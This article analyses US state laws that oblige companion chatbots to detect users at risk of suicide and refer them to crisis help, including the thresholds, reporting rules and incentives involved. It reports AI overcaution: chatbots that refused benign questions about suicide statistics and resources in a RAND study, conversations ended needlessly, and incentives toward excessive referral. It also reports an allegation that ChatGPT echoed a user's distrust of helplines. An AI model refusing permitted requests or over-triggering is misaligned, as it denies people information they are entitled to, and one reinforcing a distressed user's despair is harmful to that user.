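# How Legal Duties to Refer Users in Crisis Change AI Chatbots

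## What a referral duty asks of a chatbot

A referral duty is a legal obligation to detect users who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm and to direct them to outside help. US states have begun to place this duty on companies that offer companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. New York's duty took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. By mid-2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, all with some version of the duty, according to *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

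After families sued over users' deaths, lawmakers acted to get chatbots to steer people in danger toward human help. Whether the duties achieve that depends on how developers respond. A developer might send a hotline number to anyone who mentions death, or build a chatbot that handles such conversations well. It might also keep risky users away, or design the product so that the law does not apply.

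Suppose a woman has moved to a new city for work and has spent most evenings since then talking to a companion chatbot. One night she types that she is tired and doesn't think she wants to be here much longer. "Here" could mean the job, the city or her life. The chatbot could assume she means the job or the city and offer to help her look for apartments back home. It could ask what she meant. It could give her the number for the US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, 988, which people can call or text at any hour. Or the company could message her sister.

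Her sentence alone does not show which of these is right, and chatbots misread such sentences. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot they had lately been wondering about death, though not about how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

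### Referring, notifying and reporting

A law can require a chatbot to give a user a crisis number without requiring it to message the user's sister. A crisis referral goes only to the user, who is free to ignore it. Such a referral is the core of the New York statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), and of the clause that the California Legislature adopted. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notification that points to crisis services. An operator may do more, but the notification is the only reply to the user that either clause specifies.

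Third-party notification means telling someone else, such as a parent or an emergency contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary version for adults. The user names one adult in advance, and that person has to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to contact that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript. In the example, the sister would be notified only if the woman had already signed her up.

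A duty to refer a child to a crisis line is easily confused with a duty to notify a parent. In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, a second chatbot statute aimed at children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain more exactly that when a threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or put the child directly in touch with 988 or a similar line. An operator can therefore comply without telling any parent. An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, did contain a duty to notify, with a 12-hour limit where a parent had connected to the child's account.

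Reporting to an authority goes furthest, since it can bring police or an ambulance to someone's door. Clinicians work under legal rules about when to do this, and crisis hotlines sometimes do it too. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found no chatbot company that had done so for self-harm as of early 2026. It cites OpenAI's August 2025 policy, under which the company might refer threats against other people to the police but did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy may change. OpenAI has told the Canadian government that it is strengthening its criteria for police referral, according to *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a blog post by arcanistzed and so a weak source. Canada's proposed law, as summarized in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social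 Media Act*, would require chatbot services to take "emergency measures in crisis situations", which could cover giving a hotline number, calling a relative or calling the police.

The three duties burden the user very differently. A banner takes a moment of the woman's attention. A message to her sister discloses something she may have told nobody, and a police visit could end in a hospital stay she did not choose. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear that outcome. A user who cannot tell which duty the company is under may say too little for any detector to help her.

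### How a chatbot detects risk and responds

Most large chatbots use more than one mechanism to respond to users in crisis. Anthropic described the ones it uses for its chatbot, Claude, in December 2025, and that description is a useful outline.

Anthropic shapes the model's replies with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before a conversation starts, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for replies that people or the company judge appropriate. This training determines whether the chatbot asks the woman what she meant by "here", and in what tone.

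A separate classifier, a smaller AI model, runs alongside the chatbot and only flags passages in the conversation that suggest a user may need support. A flag triggers a prewritten banner with links to helplines in the user's country. In the banner, Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thoughts.

The model's reply and the banner therefore don't always match. The model may ask a careful question while no banner appears, or the banner may appear above a reply about apartments. A company worried about compliance probably prefers the banner, because it is a notification containing a referral, which is what the statutes describe, and an engineer can check whether it appeared. It is much harder to prove that the model asked a good question.

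Companies also differ in what happens after a possible crisis is flagged. In Claude, the conversation is meant to continue alongside the banner. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 summary, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a prompt was very likely to involve self-harm or suicide.

How much the system can take into account also matters. A filter that checks one message can detect only that the woman is tired, while one that checks the whole evening, or several weeks, might detect that she has stopped mentioning friends. Clinicians rely most on past behavior, above all earlier attempts, but most AI systems have no access to that history. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both acknowledged that keeping a model's replies safe is harder over many exchanges than in a single one.

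Every classifier needs a threshold, the risk score above which it flags a user. Three measures describe how well a given threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk.

Because few users are at risk at any moment, a detector can have high sensitivity and specificity but a low positive predictive value. Suppose 20 of 10,000 users are at risk. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flags 18 of the 20, along with about 100 of the other 9,980. Only 18 of the roughly 118 people who see the banner are at risk, a positive predictive value of about 15%. If the company lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 95%, the detector catches one more person at risk,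 but false alarms rise from about 100 to about 500 and positive predictive value drops below 4%. A company that fears a lawsuit over that one missed case more than it fears irritating 400 more users will lower the threshold. Whether this is also good for users depends on how false alarms affect them.

All three measures assume that someone knows who is "at risk", which is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in a hundred high-risk people die by suicide over the next couple of years. Researchers can't grade a detector on its ability to foresee deaths, so they have to grade it against a clinician's reading of the same words or against what users say about themselves, and the results will vary with that choice. The New York and California duties avoid this problem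 because they depend on what a user expresses, so a flag can be correct under the statute even if the user is in no danger.

### What would count as over-triggering, care or avoidance

A referral duty may lead to over-triggering, better care or avoidance. Over-triggering means giving a crisis response to people who are not in crisis, or giving one where it disrupts the help a user needs. Avoidance means shutting out users who might be at risk, or escaping the law's definition of a companion chatbot. One company can do all three at once, so it helps to decide in advance which observations count as evidence of each and what else might explain them.

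| Response | Signs | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Over-triggering | False alarms; referrals that end the conversation | The filter was in place before the duty; a trained person takes over when the chatbot stops |
| Better care | Asking about safety; asking what stands in the way of getting help; following up; users reaching help | General improvement in the models |
| Avoidance | Bans on groups of users; refusals to discuss the subject; products redefined to fall outside the law | The ban is older than the duty, or has another purpose |

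The table does not include displaying a hotline number. Search engines have done this for more than a decade with no chatbot statute in force, and chatbots did so before New York's duty began. A number on the screen is not evidence that a law changed anything or that anyone received help.

A false alarm does more harm when the chatbot refuses to answer than when it shows a banner. Anthropic intends its banner to appear for users who are discussing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. These users may not be in crisis, but they can scroll past a banner, whereas a refusal denies them the information they asked for. Saltz and Leibowicz recount a 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. In the same study, ChatGPT declined to name the best online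 resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which is the kind of information a referral is supposed to provide.

Advocates and researchers disagree about whether ending the conversation counts as a failure. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, wants chatbots to recognize distress, point to resources and then stop, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). The same article covers Kristie Carrier, who is asking a court to order "hard stops" from OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT first directed her daughter to help and later echoed the daughter's distrust of helplines. If that happened, continuing the conversation undid the referral. Saltz and Leibowicz, however, argue that cutting someone off in crisis can amount to abandonment, and that a chatbot that stops and displays a number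 is not necessarily giving adequate support by clinical standards.

When a chatbot stops replying to a user in crisis, the effect depends largely on whether a person steps in. A 2026 California bill, analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), would have the chatbot warn the user and refer her to 988 after one credible expression of crisis. After another within 72 hours, it would suspend all replies until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do, which could include contacting other people or the authorities. The bill as introduced set no deadline for the moderator, however, so a waiting user might not notice that anyone was involved. The fairest rule is to count an ended conversation as over-triggering unless a person promptly takes it up. As Hanson notes, none of the enacted state laws specifies a point at which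 a chatbot must end a conversation, so an operator that ends one has generally chosen to.

The signs of care come from clinical practice. Many crisis hotlines use a method called QPR, for question, persuade and refer. The responder asks directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves, persuades them to accept help, and only then refers them. A chatbot that gives only a hotline number skips the first two steps. It also shows only one of the five behaviors that a team led by Santos drew up in 2025 with four licensed mental health professionals, which is naming a specific resource. The other four, as reproduced by Saltz and Leibowicz, are acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, and inviting them to keep talking.

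Many people already know that the number exists, but cost, waiting lists, distrust of hospitals and fear of being held against their will keep them from using it. A chatbot can't address these obstacles if it never asks about them. Clinicians also use a "warm handoff", in which the provider personally connects the patient to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. No one has yet worked out what a warm handoff from a chatbot would be.

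The most valuable sign of care is that users reach help, but it is also the hardest to observe because the company usually can't see what they do after leaving the app. Good replies are easier to collect, but one good reply proves little, so care has to be shown by a pattern across many conversations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that tests products for children's safety, found that Claude sometimes struck the right balance between informing, listening to and referring teenagers, but often did not.

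A company that bans minors to avoid a legal duty can appear to be acting out of caution. Eichen and Leong explain that under Adam's Law, an operator that identifies minors and keeps them out must check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from nearly every other requirement, including the risk assessments and independent audits. This gives operators a strong incentive to ban teenagers, but a ban alone does not prove that a company responded to that incentive. Anthropic already required users of Claude to be 18 or older in December 2025, nine months before the governor signed Adam's Law, and gave the greater vulnerability of young users as its reason. A ban counts as avoidance when it follows the duty, and the case is stronger when the company leaves the excluded users with no other source of help.

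Operators that avoid the duty by falling outside the law's definition are harder to spot. California's definition covers any chatbot that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. The California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group opposing AB 1988, asked legislators to use New York's narrower definition instead. Several states cover only chatbots that ask personal or emotional questions unprompted, according to MultiState, and most exempt products like customer service tools and virtual assistants. An operator could avoid the law by relabeling its product, removing the chatbot's memory or stopping it from raising personal matters on its own.

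Following up also requires those last two features, memory and unprompted questions. Adam's Law will require operators to switch off persistent memory by default for children to protect them, because memory can deepen dependence on a chatbot as well as support continuity. If the operator in the example removed both features to fall outside a definition, it would have no duty to refer the woman on the night she wrote that she was tired, and its chatbot could not ask her the next evening how she was.

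## Statutes and regulators' documents: what the rules require and count

### Which chatbots carry the duty

New York's duty to refer users in crisis applies only to chatbots that meet all three parts of the state's definition of an "AI companion". *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asks emotional questions that the user did not invite, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. An operator that removed any one of these features, such as memory or unprompted questions, would avoid the duty, no matter how much time people spend talking to the chatbot.

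California's definition is harder to escape because it does not depend on whether a chatbot asks unprompted questions. It appears in the state's first chatbot statute, SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). An operator that removed its chatbot's memory could argue that the chatbot no longer sustains a relationship, but the argument might fail.

California exempts a bot used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, while New York exempts a system "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a cover letter may also talk to it about a divorce, so California's law probably covers ChatGPT, but OpenAI has a good case for being exempt in New York.

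While California was still drafting SB 243, TechNet, a technology trade association, and its allies objected in July 2025 that the bill would cover general-purpose models. *Companion chatbots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that they asked whether a practice job interview would meet a "social need" and whether a model that draws on earlier queries sustains a relationship. The committee replied that social needs are the ones people usually meet through friends, partners and family, and pointed to a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Legislators kept the core definition but added exemptions. The July version exempted only customer service bots, while the enacted law also exempts productivity and research tools, some video game characters and some smart speakers.

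In 2026, NetChoice, another industry group, asked Colorado to exclude general-purpose productivity tools from its new chatbot law. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write states' safety rules to exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition can be sensible, since a tool that formats spreadsheets has little need for a crisis protocol. But a company can avoid the duty by getting its main assistant exempted as well as by redesigning it, and an exemption would leave no change in the product for outsiders to find.

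Some exemptions also give operators a reason to make a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. California exempts a video game character only if it cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. Colorado regulators have proposed exempting simple bots that handle narrow tasks, such as billing questions, if they cannot hold a conversation about suicidal ideation. This is probably harmless for a billing assistant, but less so for a game character that a lonely teenager talks to every day, because the operator can avoid the referral duty by making the character change the subject.

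### What New York and California require

Section 1701 of New York's General Business Law bars operators from offering an AI companion without a protocol to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation and expressions of self-harm. The protocol must include at least detection and a crisis referral, according to the New York State Senate's text.

New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users in crisis, so a missed message does not by itself establish a violation. If a user typed that she didn't want to be here much longer and received no referral, the state would have to show that the operator's efforts to detect such messages were unreasonable. What counts as reasonable may change as detectors improve, which would make it risky for an operator to keep using a crude list of keywords after its competitors have adopted better ones.

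"Addressing" might require more than a notification, since the statute presents detection and referral as the minimum. But a regulator who wanted to require more would have to base the argument on that one general verb.

California's clause has a different purpose. In the July 2025 version of SB 243, the protocol was for addressing suicidal ideation that a user expressed. In the enacted version, it is for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and referral is one of the means. Referral is an odd fit for that purpose, because a hotline number does nothing to stop a chatbot from saying something dangerous in its next message. But the change gives the law more force against a chatbot that displays the number and then encourages the user's despair, because the operator could not easily defend that conversation by pointing to the number.

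The California clause also lacks the phrase "reasonable efforts". A user who expressed suicidal thoughts and received no referral could argue that this single failure broke the law, because the notification is due whenever a user expresses such thoughts. The operator could answer that its duty was to maintain a protocol, which it did. The wording supports either reading, and the choice between them could greatly affect how many missed cases a company decides it can tolerate.

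The enacted law does not require a chatbot to interrupt the interaction immediately, and the Assembly committee's list of the bill's provisions included no such requirement. But the committee's commentary on the July version described "immediate interruption of the interaction" as part of the protocol, which could lead a company to think that its chatbot must stop talking.

California operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites. This helps outsiders compare what companies promise, though a published protocol does not show how the chatbot behaves.

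The two states enforce their duties differently. In New York, only the attorney general can act under the article, by seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a state suicide prevention fund. If a court treats each day as one violation, regardless of how many users the system missed, an operator could pay at most about $5.5 million for a full year of violation. In California, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

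TechNet's coalition argued that private suits would punish companies for trivial errors, such as a glitch that delays a required notice, and asked that only the attorney general enforce the law. The injury requirement addresses part of this objection. It also concentrates a company's liability in the cases with the worst outcomes, since actual damages for a death would far exceed $1,000. Neither state penalizes an operator for showing a crisis number to someone who did not need it, so companies have a reason to lower their detection thresholds.

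### What California decided to count

SB 243 will also require each operator to file an annual report with California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027. The office will post data from the reports online. Legislators substantially changed what the reports must include while drafting the bill.

The March 2025 version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required operators to report how often they had detected suicidal ideation among users and how often the chatbot itself had brought up suicide. It would also have required regular third-party audits. The committee noted that the bill did not require the department receiving the reports to do anything with them, and suggested finding a more suitable recipient and making clear that auditors had to be independent. By July the sponsors had adopted both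 suggestions and added a requirement for a public summary of each audit.

TechNet's coalition objected that reports and audits would add significant cost for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The Assembly committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal ideation and presumably knew how often those systems flagged it. It added that independent audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework".

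The bill still included both numbers and the audits at the end of August, when legislative staff prepared the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) for the Assembly's vote. The law that the governor signed on October 13 contains none of them. It instead requires operators to report how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and to describe their protocols. Legislators removed the audits and simplified the reporting after industry objected to both, so lobbying is a plausible cause, but the drafting record does not establish it.

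A public count of detections would have made a company look worse the more distress it found. If two companies had identical users, the one with the better detector could have reported a much higher total and appeared to have the more troubled product. Some companies would have responded by detecting less or by defining suicidal ideation more narrowly. But the count would also have given the public a rough idea of how many people in distress talk to chatbots, which nobody outside the companies can now estimate well.

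Legislators dropped a requirement that operators report how many times their chatbots raised suicide. Several of the families who pressed for the law had described chatbots that introduced or encouraged thoughts of death, and this count was the only number that would have described what the chatbot itself did wrong. But operators might also have had to count the direct question that begins the QPR method, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?", alongside their chatbots' most harmful replies. A company that wanted a low number would have trained its chatbot never to ask that question, even though asking it is one of the clearest signs of care.

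The referral count they kept is the easiest number to produce but the hardest to interpret. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the operator would report about 118 referrals if each person the first detector flagged saw one banner. With the lower threshold, it would report about 518, though it would have found only one more person at risk. The count does not distinguish that person from the 400 additional false alarms.

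The count probably encourages companies to show more banners. A company might worry that a high number makes its product look dangerous, but it can also present that number as evidence of diligence, and a low number could help a plaintiff argue that the detector misses people. The count does not encourage better conversations, because a banner that the user scrolls past and a careful exchange that ends with a call to 988 each add one to the total.

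The statute also restricts the report to the items it lists. An operator cannot include its false-alarm rate or survey results on whether users called. The first reports will cover 2026, the law's first full year, so there will be no official count from before the duty took effect to compare them with.

### How the twelve state laws differ

Three of the twelve state companion chatbot laws were in effect by September 2026, those of New York, California and, most recently, Hawaii, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a comparison by three lawyers. The other nine were due to take effect in 2027. In most of the twelve states, including New York, a company may not offer a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol.

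The most important difference between the laws is what they require after the first referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must also provide "additional intervention", which the operator must define using "clinical best practices and expertise".

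Suppose the woman dismisses the banner and writes an hour later that she can't see the point of going on. An operator in New York could show her the same banner again and argue that it had done what section 1701 lists. That would be hard to defend in Oregon, where the operator would need to show that people with clinical expertise had helped decide what the chatbot does next. Clinicians do not simply repeat a phone number to a patient who has declined it. The chatbot might instead ask whether she is safe tonight, or what puts her off calling. Oregon's referral clause comes closest among the twelve laws to requiring care, but it leaves the operator to choose the experts, and clinicians have not yet agreed on best practice for a chatbot.

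Escalation alone requires less. The word could mean that a trained person reads the conversation within minutes, or that the user sees a larger banner. Its meaning depends largely on whether a regulator defines it, as Colorado has started to do.

Some of the laws also require operators to detect more kinds of trouble, including eating disorders, severe emotional crises and threats of violence to others. Each addition gives the system more to flag and probably leads to more false alarms. In Connecticut, according to Tobey and colleagues, a company may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. A company could comply by making its chatbot avoid any conversation with minors that resembles counseling, or by excluding minors altogether.

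At least three states, Hawaii, California and Colorado, require evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation. Section 22603(d) of California's SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Colorado's statute has a similar clause, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define the term "Evidence-Based Method" and cite the section of the statute where it appears. New York's article has no such requirement. Commentators disagree about which laws include the requirement, and Tobey and colleagues name only Hawaii's. Their survey missed two states and may have missed others, so a state's absence from it is weak evidence that the state lacks the requirement.

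California's law places the clause with the reporting rules rather than the duty to refer, so its effect is uncertain. The report contains a count of notifications, which an operator can produce without a scientific method. The clause has a practical purpose only if it governs the detector that triggers the notifications. A court or the Office of Suicide Prevention could reasonably read it that way, but a company could argue that it applies only to the report.

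| State | In effect | Required beyond detection and a referral | Standard for measurement or care |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | "Addressing" the risk, undefined | Reasonable efforts |
| California | January 2026 | Preventing harmful replies; a published protocol; an annual count of referrals | Evidence-based measurement |
| Hawaii | By September 2026 | No escalation duty | Evidence-based measurement |
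| Colorado | January 2027 | Escalation; an annual report with measures of reliability | Evidence-based measurement |
| Georgia | 2027 | Escalation | None found by Tobey and colleagues |
| Oregon | 2027 | Escalation; further intervention if the user remains at risk | Clinical best practices and expertise |
| Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island, Washington | 2027 | No escalation duty | None found by Tobey and colleagues |

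A bare hotline message comes closest to full compliance in New York, Hawaii and the six states in the last row. It may also satisfy California's referral clause if the chatbot's own replies are safe. It would not satisfy Adam's Law, California's newer statute for children, when a threat is credible and imminent.

### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado is trying to make the number of referrals more informative. Its statute, passed in May 2026, requires an annual report with a count much like California's. The statute also lets the attorney general add any metrics needed to judge whether a company's safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On August 11, 2026, the attorney general's office proposed rules that use this power.

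The August proposal would require an operator to report its total number of conversations in the same period, so that a regulator could tell a small company with many referrals from a large one with few. The operator would also have to report the share of its referrals that responded to messages actually involving suicidal ideation or a risk of self-harm, as judged by an evidence-based method. This share, the detector's positive predictive value, is the first number in any of these reports that would make a company look worse for sending hotline messages to people who don't need them.

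Used alone, it would have the opposite fault from California's count, because an operator can raise its accuracy by referring only people who state their intentions outright. In the example with 20 people at risk among 10,000 users, a very strict detector might flag eight of them and two others. Its accuracy would be 80%, compared with 15% for the original detector, but it would miss twelve of the people at risk instead of two.

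The Colorado Department of Law has partly anticipated this. Under its proposal, operators would have to explain how they identify and measure failures, including failures to detect people who needed a response, and disclose their metrics and how these have changed. But the proposal does not require a figure for sensitivity, so a company would have to publish its rate of false alarms while choosing how to measure missed cases. Missed cases are harder to measure because someone has to search unflagged conversations to find them.

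The department's examples of evidence-based methods are also hard to apply to chatbot conversations. They include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth item of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Clinicians validated these tools by asking people set questions and recording the answers, but a classifier reads conversations in which those questions may not appear. An operator could have reviewers apply the scale's categories to a sample of transcripts, though it would need evidence that this works. It could instead have the chatbot ask the questions. The reporting rule would then have led chatbots to ask about suicide, which the referral clauses do not require.

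The department also suggests that companies describing their protocols might explain how the system treats ambiguous statements, how it distinguishes real risk from figures of speech, and when a case goes to a human reviewer or the emergency services. They might also list any situation in which the system detects a risk but neither provides a crisis resource nor involves a person, and give the reason. A company that decided a gentle question was better than a banner could explain why there. The department could demand records or a demonstration to verify any part of a report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply.

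According to Bill Sponsor (2026), a legislative tracking site, an intermediate version of Colorado's bill would have the attorney general enforce the law and would count each offending output as a separate violation. If the final act works the same way, a flaw that affects thousands of conversations could cost a company far more than New York's daily penalty.

The rules are not yet final. The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In a letter for that hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules would still take effect on January 1, 2027, shortly after final publication, and asked for at least twelve months instead. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies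 adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding, which has some force because the current attorney general, Phil Weiser, leaves office in January 2027. Most of the letter concerns a separate law on automated decisions, which the same rules implement.

The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations called for stronger rules at Colorado's October hearing. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents whose children were harmed have criticized the statute itself, saying that phrases like "reasonable measures" leave too much to the companies. The same criticism could be made of "reasonable efforts" in New York's law. But a more exact law has a drawback too, because the step that legislators can specify most exactly is displaying a phone number.

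Even the proposed reporting schedule needs work, because the August draft would require operators to submit a report covering calendar year 2027 by July 1, 2027, halfway through that year.

### Federal inquiries, preemption and China's draft

In September 2025, before any state's referral duty took effect, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm before and after release, what they do to protect children, how they enforce their own age limits, and how they profit from users' engagement. The commission acted under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

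The orders do not require companies to refer anyone, but they could help in judging the state laws because truthful answers would show what crisis protocols the largest companies had before New York's law took effect. The findings may take years to become public. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

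Federal policy has since put pressure on the states. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that change the output of AI models conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. A proposed policy statement followed. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the commission warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement.

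Telling a distressed user about 988 seems unlikely to deceive her, so the referral duties are probably not the warning's main target. Even so, a company worried about the warning might prefer to comply without changing the model's answers, by showing a banner from a separate classifier instead of training the model to ask about safety. The warning doesn't forbid that training, but it could encourage companies to choose the banner, which is less useful.

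Trump's order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws, with an exception for those that protect children. New York's and California's referral duties cover users of every age. If Congress adopted such a law with a narrow exception, the duties might still cover a teenager but not the woman in the example. A Senate bill introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act, would instead ban AI companions for minors.

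The draft rules on humanlike AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would require much more than any of the US referral clauses. When a user explicitly speaks of suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would collect those contacts' details at registration for children and older people.

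The weakness of a bare referral is that nobody finds out whether the user followed it. The draft addresses this by taking the decision away from the user. The woman's message about not wanting to be here might not be explicit enough to trigger the rule, but if she said more, a stranger would join the conversation and her sister could receive a call she had not agreed to. Providers would need trained staff at all hours, and small ones might find it cheaper to stop their chatbots from discussing distress at all. Users who knew the rule could also avoid triggering it by choosing vaguer words.

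## Economic models of over-reporting

### The threshold rule

In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the company's threshold depended on how it weighed one missed case against about 400 false alarms. The same comparison gives a general rule for when to refer a user.

Let p be the probability that a user is at risk, given everything the detector can take into account. Let L be the company's loss from a missed case, including lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity, and let C be its cost of a needless referral, such as an annoyed user who closes the app. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it refers the user, it loses C only when the user was not at risk, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. It does better by referring when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

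p > C/(C + L)

Suppose C is 1 and L is 4 before any law, so the company refers users whose risk is above 20%. A new law then raises L to 99, and the threshold drops to 1%.

Those figures include only the company's costs. Suppose each needless referral also costs users 9, through interruption, embarrassment or lost trust, for a total of 10, and that 99 is the full social cost of a missed case. The threshold that minimizes total expected cost is then 10/109, or about 9%. Before the law, the company failed to refer users with a risk between 9% and 20%, for whom a referral was worthwhile on average. Now it refers them, but it also refers users with a risk between 1% and 9%, for whom a referral does more harm than good on average. For a user with a 5% risk, doing nothing has an expected cost of about 5, while a referral has an expected cost of 9.5, of which the company bears less than 1.

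The company refers too many users because it now pays the full cost of its missed cases but only a tenth of the cost of its false alarms. With some other numbers, it would not refer too many.

| Change to the example | Company's threshold under the law | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% |
| Needless referrals cost users nothing | 1% | 1% |
| A missed case does 990 of harm, not 99 | 1% | 1% |
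| The law raises L only to 9.9 | 9% | 9% |
| The law raises L only to 6 | 14% | 9% |
| The company also pays users 9 for each needless referral | 9% | 9% |

Much of the disagreement about over-triggering concerns the second and third rows. Someone who pictures a missed case as a death will think it far more than ten times as bad as an unwanted banner, and may conclude that a 1% threshold is about right. But most people at risk do not die by suicide, and the calculation should count only the harm a referral would have prevented. If a hotline message helps one at-risk user in ten, a harm of 990 counts as 99. The company's own loss is not reduced in this way, because a plaintiff can cite a missing banner even if the user would have ignored it.

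Real companies may face more lopsided costs than those in the example. A banner costs almost nothing to display, while a lawsuit over a death could cost millions of dollars, so a company following the rule would show banners even when the risk is very low. Ending a conversation costs more, especially for a company that earns money from long conversations. The rule therefore implies many more needless banners than needless refusals.

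Engineers know a version of this calculation as Chow's rule. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies the rule to systems that must either act or escalate a case, and treats the threshold for escalating as an economic choice that should move "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise. This is good advice when everyone shares the stakes, but when a law raises them only for the company, the same adjustment can make users worse off.

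The company could also build a better detector. In *Removable Defects*, the cost of running a detector good enough for higher stakes grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. But the number of labeled fatal cases needed to prove from data that a detector almost never misses one grows in proportion to the stakes. Chatbot companies have few such cases because they rarely learn what happened to a user, so lowering the threshold is probably cheaper.

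The rule also leaves out the option of asking users what they mean, which may be the most useful response to the woman who wrote that she didn't want to be here much longer. Suppose a question costs 1 in total and always reveals the truth, so the chatbot refers only people who are at risk. The expected cost is then 1 for every user. On the social costs above, asking is better than doing nothing when the risk is above about 1%, and better than an immediate referral when the risk is below 90%. Real questions work less well because people conceal suicidal thoughts, so the true range is narrower. A company might still avoid asking because the question leaves a record that the company suspected a risk, which could raise L if the conversation later went badly.

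If companies follow the rule and keep the same detector, they should send more referrals after a law raises L, and a smaller share of those referrals should reach people at risk. If referrals rose but that share didn't fall, this would count against the account and suggest that the detector had improved. No change in either would be harder to interpret, since the law might have added little to L, or companies might have lowered their thresholds earlier because families were already suing.

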